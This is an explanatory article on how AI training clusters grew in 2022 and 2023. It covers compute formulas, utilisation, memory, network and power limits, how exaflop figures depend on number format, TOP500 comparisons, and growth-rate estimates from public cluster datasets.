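# The growth of AI training clusters in 2022 and 2023, and the limits set by memory, networks and power

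## What a training cluster is and how its size is measured

An AI training cluster is a large set of specialised chips on one site, linked by a fast network, that a developer can use to train a single AI model. Some researchers call it an AI supercomputer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) includes a system in its dataset if it stands on one contiguous campus, contains chips suited to large-scale AI training, and reaches at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time.

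Systems with more than 10,000 such chips were rare in 2019. In 2022 and 2023 companies built them to train language models, and the leading chip changed from Nvidia's A100 to its successor, the H100. Memory, the network and the electricity supply also limit what a cluster can do, and two short formulas show where each limit applies.

### One training step

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and fixed rules for combining them with input text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which average about 3.9 characters of English in Meta's Llama 3 models. Training repeats a cycle, called a training step, many times. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a large model with 405 billion parameters, trained for most of the run on 16 million tokens per step.

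Each step starts with a forward pass, in which the chips run the tokens through the model's layers, predict the next token at every position, and measure how far the predictions are from the real text. In the backward pass, the chips work from the last layer to the first and calculate the gradients, which are how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. The weight update then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, and the next step begins with new text.

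In a cluster, different groups of chips process different parts of the same batch of tokens. Before the model is updated, the groups have to add up their gradients so that all copies of the model change in the same way. This exchange, called an all-reduce, happens at every training step, so a slow network can slow the whole run.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Most of the work in a training step is matrix multiplication, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. In the forward pass, for each token, a chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter.

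The backward pass costs twice as much. For every matrix multiplication in the forward pass it needs two of the same size: one gives the gradients of the parameters, the other gives the gradients of the layer's inputs, which the calculation for the preceding layer requires. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online book by Jacob Austin and colleagues (2025), has the derivation in matrix form. If N tokens pass through a weight matrix of P rows and M columns, the forward pass takes 2NPM FLOP and the backward pass 4NPM. Since P × M is the number of parameters in the matrix, the total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

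training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training compute here means all the FLOP spent on training one model. The weight update adds very little, because it happens once per step and a step covers millions of tokens. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) counts GPT-3's training compute the same way in an appendix.

Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The same rule can estimate the number of tokens from the compute budget and parameter count. Meta budgeted 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its 405-billion-parameter model, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

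The rule omits some of the computation in the attention layers, where the model relates each token to others in the same sequence. This work grows with the length of the sequence and involves no parameters. For a typical design, How To Scale Your Model gives it as a fraction T/8D of the rest, where T is the sequence length in tokens and D is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. The largest Llama 3 model has a width of 16,384. At its usual training length of 8,192 tokens, the omitted work is about 6% of the rest. At 131,072 tokens, the longest sequences in its training, it would roughly equal the rest. Meta used long sequences only in a late stage of about 800 billion tokens, so they add little to the total.

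Counting all the parameters of a sparse model is a more serious mistake. The rule as written holds for a dense model, in which every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many alternative blocks, so only the active parameters count. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, reports 501.3 billion total parameters for its sparse model, 23.4 billion active parameters, and 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for that stage with active parameters, and using the total would make the estimate about 21 times too high.

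### From the chip to the cluster

AI training runs on accelerators, which are chips built for matrix arithmetic. Nvidia's are called graphics processing units (GPUs) because they were first used for graphics, and Google's are called tensor processing units (TPUs). Both kinds combine a core that multiplies matrices with a stack of fast memory beside it. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* treats these as the chip's essential parts. The memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), holds the model and its working data.

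NVIDIA's data sheet for the A100 (2021) lists 80 gigabytes of HBM for the larger version of the chip and a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. It also lists 624 trillion for the same format, but that rate applies only to sparse matrices, in which many of the entries are zero. Pilz and colleagues count only the rate without sparsity. The peak on ordinary 32-bit numbers is 19.5 trillion, so a peak figure should be given with its number format.

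One A100 cannot hold a large model. At two bytes per parameter, 70 billion parameters fill 140 gigabytes before any working data is added, so developers split the model across several chips. These chips are grouped first into nodes. A node is one server, usually with eight accelerator chips. Inside an A100 node, Nvidia's NVLink connections carry 600 gigabytes per second for each chip, almost ten times the rate of a standard server connection at the time, according to NVIDIA (2020).

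Cables and switches join the nodes. In the cluster that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model, each rack held two servers with eight H100 GPUs each. A pod had 192 racks, or 3,072 GPUs, and the cluster had eight pods, or about 24,000 GPUs. The training run used up to 16,000 of them. The links between GPUs in different servers ran at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second.

All these connections, including the one between a chip and its own memory, have two separate properties. Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection can move per second. Latency is the delay before a transfer can finish, however small it is. To a first approximation:

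transfer time = latency + (bytes ÷ bandwidth)

Meta's engineers measured latencies of up to tens of microseconds across their network. If a link has a latency of 20 microseconds and a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second, a one-gigabyte transfer takes about 20 milliseconds, and latency adds almost nothing to that. A one-kilobyte transfer takes about 20 microseconds, nearly all of it latency, so ten times the bandwidth would make no noticeable difference. At one megabyte, latency and bandwidth contribute equally to the transfer time. A cluster can therefore have too little bandwidth for its large exchanges and still lose time to latency on its small ones.

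### The compute identity

The number of FLOP that a cluster contributes to a training run follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, presents this as one of two ways to estimate training compute. The other is to count operations, as the 6-FLOP rule does. When both methods can be used, their results should agree.

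A cluster of 16,000 A100s, each with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, has a total peak of 16,000 × 3.12 × 10^14, or about 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If 40% of that peak goes into useful training, the cluster sustains about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A 90-day run, which lasts 7.8 million seconds, then performs about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Together, the two formulas give training times. The model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take this cluster a little over five weeks to train, and Meta's 405-billion-parameter model would take it 220 days. On 16,384 H100s, each delivering about 400 trillion useful FLOP/s by Meta's measurements, the larger model takes 67 days. These times exclude stoppages. Meta's cluster did useful work for more than 90% of the elapsed time, so 67 days of training would take at most 74 days in total.

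These sums also show that developers need so many chips more for computing power than for memory. How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* works through the 70-billion-parameter case on Google's TPU v5p. About 225 chips would have enough memory for the run, but they would take 1,752 days. A full installation of 8,960 chips, at 40% utilisation, would finish in 44 days.

### What utilisation measures

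Utilisation is the share of a cluster's peak FLOP/s that goes into useful training. Engineers usually calculate it from the number of tokens processed per second. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses the common definition, which divides the measured rate by the highest possible rate. The highest possible rate is the cluster's peak FLOP/s divided by the FLOP required per token. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the example cluster could process at most 11.9 million tokens per second if the computation for attention is ignored. A measured rate of 4.75 million would mean a utilisation of 40%.

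This quantity, "model FLOPs utilisation", counts only the operations that the model requires. Chips often perform more, because developers save memory by discarding some intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. "Hardware FLOPs utilisation" includes this repeated work, so it is higher. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling such systems, cites a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips with 57.8% utilisation by the hardware measure and 46.2% by the model measure, which means about a fifth of the operations were repeats. Only the model measure is safe for comparing clusters, so "utilisation" refers to that measure from here on.

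Utilisation for large language models is well below 100%. *Estimation*, the notes to Epoch AI's database, gives a typical range of 30–50% for large distributed runs, and Meta's 38–43% falls in the middle. Some of the loss occurs within the chip. According to *All About Rooflines*, in How To Scale Your Model, an H100 usually reaches only 80–85% of its advertised peak. If an outsider knows the chips and the duration but has to guess the utilisation, the highest estimate of the total computation is 1.7 times the lowest. The 90-day run above could have performed anywhere from 1.2 to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. For that reason, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when a developer has published enough detail.

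### Where the limits enter

Memory and network speeds affect utilisation. If an accelerator's HBM supplies numbers more slowly than its core can multiply them, the core sits idle part of the time and cannot sustain its peak rate. The core can also sit idle while it waits for results from other chips. Software can avoid much of this waiting by moving data for the next calculation while the current one runs, but the slower of the two activities still limits the overall speed.

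The factors in the identity also affect each other. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs and kept 16 million tokens per step, each group of chips had less work between exchanges, and utilisation fell from 43% to 41%. Based on Meta's rounded per-chip rates, doubling the hardware gave about 1.86 times the useful FLOP/s. The loss is small, but it shows that utilisation may not hold if the chip count grows tenfold.

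The electric power available at a site limits how many chips a cluster there can have, because the grid connection has to supply them all at once. Power, in watts, is the rate at which equipment uses electricity; energy, in watt-hours, is the amount it uses over a period. An A100 in a server has a maximum rating of 400 watts, so 16,000 of them can draw 6.4 megawatts. Over 90 days at that rate, they would consume 13.8 gigawatt-hours, and energy use determines much of the electricity bill. Servers, switches and cooling add to both figures. A longer run with fewer chips could use the same energy and need far less power, but developers who want a result within a few months do not have that choice.

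### Why forecasters track cluster size

Forecasters of AI progress care about training compute because capability has tended to rise with it, in some cases predictably. Meta's team fitted curves to small models trained with at most 10^22 FLOP, together with the older Llama 2 models, and used them to predict the 405-billion-parameter model's score on a test of science questions. The forecast was only slightly too low. But developers do not always disclose the compute behind their models. In *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch AI asked researchers to do so, partly so that others could separate the effect of scale from that of better algorithms. Clusters are harder to conceal. Pilz and colleagues assembled their dataset largely from company announcements and public records, and they attribute most of the growth in training compute, 4–5 times a year since 2010, to larger and faster clusters.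 Still, information about a cluster may give only a rough estimate of the compute used to train a model. Epoch AI had to base its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 on second-hand reports of hardware and duration, and places it in a class of estimates that may be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction. An owner may also divide a cluster among several jobs, so the actual training run may have been much smaller than the largest the cluster could support.

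## The clusters built in 2022 and 2023, and what their exaflops mean

Most public information about these clusters comes from their owners. Some announcements describe chips already in use, while others describe plans or the largest system a customer could in principle rent. Owners often quote speeds in exaflops (10^18 FLOP/s) without giving the number format. The same cluster can have a speed of half an exaflop or almost sixty, depending on the format.

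### Meta's Research SuperCluster

When Meta (2022) announced its Research SuperCluster on 24 January 2022, the system had 760 servers with eight A100s each, or 6,080 chips, and Meta's researchers were already training models on it. The company planned to expand it to 16,000 chips by mid-2022. It expected the complete system to deliver "nearly 5 exaflops of mixed precision compute" and to be the world's fastest AI supercomputer.

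Meta (2023) reported the full 16,000 A100s on 18 May 2023, roughly ten months after the planned date. The real delay may have been shorter, because Meta did not say when the last chips began running. Its first announcement had mentioned shortages of chips, optical parts and construction materials. *Building a 5-Exaflop Supercomputer for Meta-AI Research*, by two Meta engineers (Saladi and Bray, 2023), described the cluster at the same size that October. A Meta spokesperson told Peckham (2022), in *Facebook Parent Meta’s New AI Supercomputer Will Be ‘World’s Fastest’*, that the network design allowed no more than 16,000 GPUs. To go further, Meta had to build new clusters, including two with 24,576 GPUs each.

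The chip count was high for 2022 but not a record. Meta already had a cluster, designed in 2017, with 22,000 V100s, the generation before the A100. The totals in Pilz and colleagues' dataset imply a 16-bit peak of about 130 trillion FLOP/s for a V100, against 312 trillion for an A100. On that basis, the old cluster had a peak of about 2.8 exaflops and the new system's first 6,080 A100s had only 1.9, so the new system overtook the old one only when the later chips arrived.

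Meta's researchers shared both clusters. The V100 system ran 35,000 training jobs a day, so most must have been small or short. On the new system, Meta trained its 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with 2,048 A100s, about an eighth of the eventual 16,000. The run covered 1.4 trillion tokens in 21 days, at 380 tokens per second for each GPU. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, each chip did 148 trillion useful FLOP/s, just under 48% of its peak. All 16,000 chips at the same efficiency would have finished in less than three days, but Meta preferred to run a few large jobs alongside many smaller ones.

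### Microsoft's systems for OpenAI

Microsoft builds OpenAI's clusters in its Azure cloud. The system it announced in May 2020 had 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 CPU cores and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, later identified the GPUs as V100s in the slides for a talk, *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation*. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on this system.

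Much less is known about its successor, on which OpenAI trained GPT-4. *Microsoft supercomputers*, by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, collects Microsoft's public statements, including a 2024 speech in which Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, said that it delivered the GPT-4 system in 2022. Scott gave no chip count, but he compared the 2020 machine to a shark, the GPT-4 machine to an orca and the next one to a whale. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, noted that an orca is twice as long as a great white shark and three times as heavy, but the comparison is far too loose to show how large the system was. Its location is also uncertain. Pilz and colleagues consider Iowa likely, and in September 2023 Microsoft disclosed a supercomputer there that it called one of the largest in the world, but it did not say when the machine had started work.

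The usual figure for GPT-4, 25,000 A100s running for about 90 days, is an outside estimate. The blogger geohot (2023) repeated it without a source in *A Really Big Computer* and put the training compute at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Online discussions traced the chip count to a note from the bank JP Morgan. Patel and Wong (2023) also treated GPT-4 as a model trained on A100s in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. The numbers are consistent. At peak throughput, 25,000 A100s would perform 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so geohot's total implies a utilisation of 49%, at the upper end of the normal range. But a smaller cluster running for longer would give the same total, so this consistency is not independent evidence for the chip count.

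In November 2023 Microsoft revealed part of a third system when it entered a machine called Eagle in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. The ranking uses the LINPACK benchmark, which measures the speed of 64-bit arithmetic. Eagle had 14,400 H100s in 1,800 servers and ranked third with a score of 561 petaflops, or 0.561 exaflops. According to insideHPC's *A New Day for the TOP500* (2023), no cloud system had ever ranked so high. The first cloud system in the top ten, Microsoft's Voyager, had ranked tenth two years earlier.

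Eagle was part of a larger cluster. In a Microsoft video, Russinovich said that the company built the system to train OpenAI's next large models, and that the 14,400 chips were "just a fraction of the ultimate scale of that supercomputer". Eagle is very unlikely to have trained GPT-4, contrary to what DatacenterDynamics supposed. Microsoft delivered the GPT-4 system in 2022 and was still bringing the larger cluster around Eagle online in November 2023, and Lockwood lists the two as separate generations. Microsoft has not disclosed the later cluster's full size.

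Russinovich said that by May 2024 Microsoft was installing the equivalent of five Eagles every month. DatacenterDynamics converted this to 72,000 H100s a month. These were spread over many data centres, so the figure measures the growth of Microsoft's whole fleet rather than the size of its largest cluster.

### The other large systems

Google opened a private preview of its H100-based A3 machines on 10 May 2023. In *Announcing A3 supercomputers with NVIDIA H100 GPUs, purpose-built for AI*, Kim and Kleban (2023) promised "up to 26 exaFlops of AI performance" but did not name a number format. A Google spokeswoman told AIwire, in *Google's New AI-Focused 'A3' Supercomputer Has 26,000 GPUs* (2023), that Google could put up to 26,000 GPUs "in a single cluster" for its largest customers, though not at every location.

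Press reports presented this maximum as an existing machine and disagreed about where it was. DatacenterDynamics described the 26,000 GPUs as the pooled resources of several facilities, which would mean they were not one training cluster. The spokeswoman's statement is more direct and should carry more weight, but it still describes an option. Futurum Group's *Google Cloud Set to Launch NVIDIA-Powered A3 GPU Virtual Machines* (2023) reported that Google planned to make A3 machines generally available in September 2023, the month after its Next conference. Customers could then rent servers with eight GPUs each, but that does not show that anyone had a cluster of 26,000.

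Google relied on TPUs for its own models, and in this period mainly on the TPU v4, which it connects in large groups called pods. Pilz and colleagues' totals imply that a TPU v4 has about 27% of an H100's 16-bit peak, so the 6,144-chip training run mentioned earlier had a combined peak of about 1.7 exaflops. Google seldom publishes details of its TPU installations. The dataset contains 72,000 TPU v4s, and Pilz and colleagues estimate that it covers less than 4% of all the TPUs Google has produced.

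Amazon rents out large groups of networked GPUs as UltraClusters. In 2020 it described the A100 version as having "more than 4,000" chips, and in 2023 it announced clusters of 20,000 H100s. Pilz and colleagues left the H100 clusters out of their analysis because Amazon did not say whether all the chips were on one campus. CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, built a cluster for the start-up Inflection. The dataset includes a system for the Inflection-2 model, based only on reports about the training run, and its compilers could not confirm which system Inflection used for the next version.

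Nvidia's own cluster, Eos, ranked ninth in the TOP500 in November 2023 with 121.4 petaflops. TOP500's *Highlights* (2023) gives Eos's total as 485,888 cores but doesn't give a chip count, which can be worked out by comparison with another cluster, Eagle. Eagle's current entry, under TOP500's *Microsoft Azure*, shows 2,073,600 cores. Each of its 1,800 servers has eight H100s and two 48-core CPUs, which leaves exactly 132 cores per H100. An Eos server has eight H100s and two 56-core CPUs, or 1,168 cores, so the Eos total corresponds to exactly 416 servers and 3,328 H100s. Pilz and colleagues inferred chip counts for many other listed systems in a similar way.

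| System | Announced or listed | Working | Chips | Status of the chip count | Advertised exaflops and format | 16-bit peak, exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Research SuperCluster, first phase | January 2022 | January 2022 | 6,080 A100 | Running | None | 1.9 |
| Meta Research SuperCluster, complete | January 2022 | Planned for mid-2022; reported May 2023 | 16,000 A100 | Planned in 2022; running in 2023 | Nearly 5, "mixed precision" | 5.0 |
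| Microsoft's GPT-4 system | May 2024, without its size | 2022 | 25,000 A100 | Outside estimate | None | 7.8 |
| Google A3 | May 2023 | Full size unconfirmed | 26,000 H100 | "Up to" | Up to 26, no format given | 26 |
| Amazon H100 UltraClusters | 2023 | Unconfirmed | 20,000 H100 | Announced; single site unconfirmed | – | 20 |
| Microsoft Eagle | November 2023 | November 2023 | 14,400 H100 | Running; part of a larger cluster | 0.561, 64-bit LINPACK | 14 |
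| Nvidia Eos | November 2023 | By November 2023 | 3,328 H100 | Running; inferred from cores | 0.121, 64-bit LINPACK | 3.3 |

The last column is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak 16-bit speed without sparsity, which is 312 trillion FLOP/s for an A100 and about 1,000 trillion for an H100. The H100 rate comes from Pilz and colleagues' figure of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s for xAI's Colossus, which has 200,000 chips of the H100 family.

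On this common basis, the two largest systems are also the least certain to have existed at full size. Among clusters with a confirmed chip count, Eagle had almost three times the peak performance of Meta's complete system, with 1,600 fewer chips. The difference is entirely due to Eagle using H100s instead of A100s.

### Why one cluster has several speeds

A computer stores a number with a fractional part in a fixed number of bits. With 64 bits it can keep about 16 significant decimal digits, with 32 bits about seven, and with 16 bits about three. Shorter numbers need less memory. The circuits that multiply them are also much smaller, so more of these circuits fit on one chip.

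Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can build up over many steps, but neural networks can be trained with much less precise numbers. According to Pilz and colleagues, developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit formats in the late 2010s and later began to adopt 8-bit formats. In "mixed precision" training, the chips do the computationally intensive matrix multiplications with 16-bit numbers and keep more sensitive values in 32 bits. Developers rarely report which format they used, so nobody outside the companies can say exactly when 8-bit training became common. For the clusters of 2022 and 2023, peak 16-bit performance is the safest basis for comparison.

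LINPACK, a benchmark from the older tradition of scientific computing, solves n linear equations with n unknowns in 64-bit arithmetic. This takes about (2/3)n³ FLOP, and the score is that count divided by the running time. Eagle's run took 1,950 seconds, according to Lockwood. At 561 petaflops, the chips performed 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, enough to solve about 11.8 million equations. The coefficients alone would need 1.1 petabytes, nearly all the high-bandwidth memory of 14,400 chips with 80 gigabytes each. LINPACK therefore measures the speed the whole machine can sustain on a very large problem, including the time spent exchanging data between chips.

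A peak figure, by contrast, is calculated without measuring the cluster. Even in 64-bit arithmetic, Eagle's benchmark run reached only 66% of the 847-petaflop peak given in the TOP500 list.

A cluster's peak speed is higher when it calculates with shorter numbers. Eagle's 16-bit peak is about 14 exaflops, and Pilz and colleagues put its 8-bit peak at 29. The peak doubles again for sparse matrices, in which half the entries are zeros in a regular pattern, but ordinary training does not use such matrices. At the sparse rate, Eagle's 8-bit peak would be about 58 exaflops, roughly a hundred times its LINPACK score.

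Two A100 systems show how much confusion this can cause. Meta's "nearly 5 exaflops" for 16,000 A100s matches the 16-bit peak without sparsity almost exactly. Leonardo, a European research system in Italy, was to have about 14,000 A100s, and Peckham reported an advertised speed of ten exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. That is 714 trillion FLOP/s per chip, more than twice the A100's normal 16-bit rate and somewhat above even the 624 trillion with sparsity. Leonardo's figure almost certainly assumes sparsity, with the rest explained by rounding or a slightly different chip. Comparing the two advertised figures directly would therefore make Leonardo look twice as fast as Meta's system, with fewer chips.

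Google's 26 exaflops, divided among 26,000 H100s, comes to 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, which is the 16-bit rate without sparsity. AIwire interpreted the figure as TF32, a shortened form of the 32-bit format. Nvidia's chips process TF32 at half the 16-bit rate, so a TF32 peak would reach 26 exaflops only with sparsity included. The figure fits both interpretations, and under either one the cluster's 16-bit peak without sparsity is 26 exaflops.

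No single factor converts LINPACK scores to 16-bit peaks, because chip designers divide the space on a chip differently between the formats. The following figures divide three systems' scores from the November 2023 list by their approximate chip counts:

| Chip and system | LINPACK score per chip, trillion FLOP/s | 16-bit peak per chip, trillion FLOP/s | Peak divided by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X, in Frontier | 32 | About 390 | 12 |
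| Nvidia A100, in Leonardo | 17 | 312 | 18 |
| Nvidia H100, in Eagle | 39 | About 1,000 | 26 |

### Eagle and Frontier

Frontier, the US government's machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, led the TOP500 list on which Microsoft's Eagle first appeared. It scored 1.194 exaflops on the LINPACK benchmark, 2.1 times as much as Eagle, and was the only machine on the list above one exaflop.

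Frontier and Eagle were about equal on paper for AI training. Frontier has roughly 37,000 AMD MI250X accelerators, each with a 16-bit peak of 390 trillion FLOP/s. Together they reach about 14 exaflops, the same as Eagle. Frontier has 2.6 times as many chips, but each reaches 83% of an H100's LINPACK score and only 39% of its 16-bit peak. The larger chip count therefore gives Frontier a clear lead in 64-bit arithmetic but barely makes up for the slower chips in 16-bit.

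Comparing figures in different formats leads to a worse mistake. With both systems in 16-bit arithmetic, Google's full A3 configuration would have had 1.8 times Frontier's peak. Dividing Google's 26 exaflops by Frontier's 1.194, which is in a different format, gives a ratio of 22.

Frontier's owners also measured it at lower precision, using a newer benchmark called HPL-MxP. The machine does most of the calculation with short numbers, then corrects the result until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. Frontier reached 9.95 exaflops this way, 8.3 times its LINPACK score and about 70% of its 16-bit peak. HPL-MxP is closer to AI work than LINPACK is, but solving equations is still different from training a model. Actual training speed also depends on software. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that AMD's later MI300X was less useful for large-scale training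 than the H100, despite a higher theoretical peak. Frontier could have a similar handicap, so its 14 exaflops may have been less useful to an AI developer than Eagle's.

The choice of measure matters even more when comparing a GPU cluster with a system that has no accelerators. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with no GPUs, came fourth on the same list with 442 petaflops, about four-fifths of Eagle's score, but Eagle's peak in 8-bit arithmetic is almost seven times Fugaku's.

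Analysts often express a cluster's computing power in H100-equivalents, its speed divided by that of one H100. This number also depends on the number format used to measure speed. Frontier equals about 14,400 H100s by peak 16-bit speed, but about 30,600 by its score on LINPACK, which uses 64-bit arithmetic.

### What the TOP500 list leaves out

Entry to the TOP500 is voluntary, and most companies that own large AI clusters stay out. According to Pilz and colleagues, the main reasons are that the benchmark takes up chips and engineers that could be earning money, and that competitors can learn about the size of a company's systems from a published score. The benchmark run is a small expense. Eagle's took half an hour, or 7,800 GPU-hours. Preparation takes longer, because engineers have to tune the software and keep thousands of chips free, but secrecy is probably the stronger motive for a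 company that spends billions on hardware.

The companies that did enter in 2023 had products or services to promote. Microsoft rents machines like Eagle to customers, which ServeTheHome's *Microsoft Azure Eagle is a Paradigm Shifting Cloud Supercomputer* (2023) described as perhaps the best thing about it. Nvidia sells the servers from which it built Eos. Both companies could choose how many chips to test and still get the publicity.

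Other companies have claimed a rank without an official score. In 2020 Microsoft said that its 10,000-GPU system would be among the top five. Four years later Russinovich still called it the "#5 supercomputer" in his slides, a rank that Lockwood marks as unconfirmed. Meta gave no LINPACK scores for its clusters, so Peckham estimated them. He put the full Research SuperCluster at 227 petaflops by scaling up the score of a smaller A100 system that Nvidia owns. That may be too low, because the cluster would reach about 270 petaflops at the score per chip that Leonardo later achieved. Peckham also estimated 135 petaflops for Meta's older V100 cluster, which would have placed it third on the list in January 2022, though it had run for years without appearing there.

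The gap has widened since then. In November 2026 the list was led by LineShine, a Chinese system with 2.198 exaflops, and Eagle was seventh with its original score. LineShine has no accelerators (翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*). When it first took the lead in June, experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) thought the result might reflect China's wish for self-sufficiency more than its position in AI. The November edition had just 27 new systems, the fewest in the list's history (Xinhua, 2026, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*). Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, linked the low number to AI data centres absorbing the new hardware, as did the list's organisers.

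All 500 systems on the list together scored 19.57 exaflops in November 2026. 翁 cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's installed AI computing power was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. If these were real H100s that performed as well as Eagle's, their combined LINPACK score would be roughly 585 exaflops, 30 times the list's total. The true ratio could be lower because newer AI chips may do relatively worse in 64-bit arithmetic, but most of the world's large-scale computing would still be outside the ranking.

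Datasets built from public reports fill only part of the gap. Pilz and colleagues estimate that theirs captures 10–20% of the world's AI cluster capacity as of early 2025, and coverage varies widely by company. It includes about 43% of the H100s that Meta was thought to own at the end of 2024, 14–25% of Microsoft's, less than 5% of Google's and none of Amazon's. The clusters' starting dates are also approximate, because Pilz and colleagues usually use the date of the first public report, which they expect to be a few weeks to a few months late.

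The evidence linking clusters to particular models is weaker still. Pilz and colleagues could find a plausible cluster for only about half of the 25 largest known training runs up to March 2025, and official confirmation of the cluster used for about a third.

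## How fast clusters have grown

Pilz and colleagues collected data on 501 systems that started work between 2019 and early 2025, and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the ten fastest known systems when they started. The 16-bit performance of these leading systems grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, doubling roughly every nine months. The growth rate for 2022 and 2023 alone is much less clear, because the fastest known system was the same in June of both years.

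### The dataset and its growth rates

To find the systems, Pilz and colleagues searched Google for phrases such as "GPU cluster" over successive 12-day periods and had a language model extract names and chip counts from the results. This search covered more than 20,000 websites and produced about 2,500 possible systems. They added entries from the TOP500 and from Epoch AI's database of AI models, and checked the candidates by hand. Before fitting trends, they removed planned systems, probable duplicates and clusters that might span several sites.

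The trend assumes that performance grows by the same factor, g, every year:

performance after t years = starting performance × g^t

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, and its slope gives g. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g, which is 8.9 months for the central estimate of 2.54. The 90% confidence interval for g is 2.35 to 2.74, which corresponds to a doubling time of 8.3 to 9.7 months. The interval reflects how widely the 57 systems scatter around the line, but it does not account for large systems that nobody reported.

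| Growth factor per year, 2019 to March 2025 (90% interval) | All leading systems | Leading company systems |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 2.54 (2.35–2.74) | 2.69 (2.47–2.92) |
| Number of chips | 1.60 (1.45–1.78) | 1.82 (1.66–2.00) |
| 16-bit performance per chip | 1.60 (1.49–1.71) | 1.50 (1.44–1.57) |
| Hardware cost, in 2025 dollars | 1.92 (1.76–2.11) | 2.06 (1.88–2.26) |
| 16-bit performance per dollar | 1.36 (1.29–1.42) | 1.33 (1.28–1.39) |
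| Performance in the fastest format of 8, 16 or 32 bits | 2.55 (2.34–2.78) | 3.00 (2.76–3.27) |

The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so they contributed equally to the overall growth of about 2.6 times a year. Chips in leading clusters improved faster than AI chips in general, whose 16-bit speed grew by a factor of 1.38 a year, probably because the clusters' owners buy the newest chips.

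The same growth can also be split into spending on leading systems, which grew by a factor of 1.92 a year, and performance per dollar, which grew by a factor of 1.36. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about two-thirds of the total. The cost figures are rough, because few companies publish what they paid. For most systems, Pilz and colleagues multiplied the price of the chips by about 1.7 to cover servers and networking, then subtracted a bulk discount. They expect the result to be within a factor of three of the true cost in 90% of cases. If every estimate were off by the same factor, the growth rate would still be correct, but it could be wrong if discounts grew or shrank over the years.

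Company systems grew much faster than those of governments and universities, which grew by a factor of 1.9 a year (1.6–2.2). If both groups had the same underlying rate, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. Public systems started out larger, but by March 2025 the biggest of them, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. Even the public rate was higher than that of the leading machine on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, whose 64-bit performance grew by a factor of 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023.

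### From larger clusters to larger training runs

Training compute grew faster than the clusters did. Sevilla and Roldan (2024) estimated that the compute for the largest models increased 4.2 times a year between 2018 and 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9. The rest of the increase came mostly from longer runs. Frymire (2024) found that the duration of the ten largest runs grew 1.4 times a year. In the compute identity, each quantity can have its own growth rate, and for company systems in their fastest format the product is:

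1.83 (chips) × 1.65 (speed per chip) × 1.4 (duration) ≈ 4.2

On a logarithmic scale, chip count contributes 42% of the growth, chip speed 35% and duration 23%. Utilisation contributes nothing because Pilz and colleagues assumed it stayed constant at 40%.

The match is exact only with the rates for each cluster's fastest number format. Those rates count an H100 cluster at its 8-bit speed from the day it opened, whether or not anyone trained with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit rates, the product is about 3.8, which is still inside the interval for training compute.

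Pilz and colleagues also examined how close the largest training runs came to using all of the largest company clusters. They used the compute identity to calculate the peak performance each run needed, again assuming 40% utilisation.

From 2019 to 2025, the largest company systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. The required performance grew slightly faster than the systems' performance, by 3.4 times a year compared with 3.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the difference were real, the gap would take about 18 years to close at those rates.

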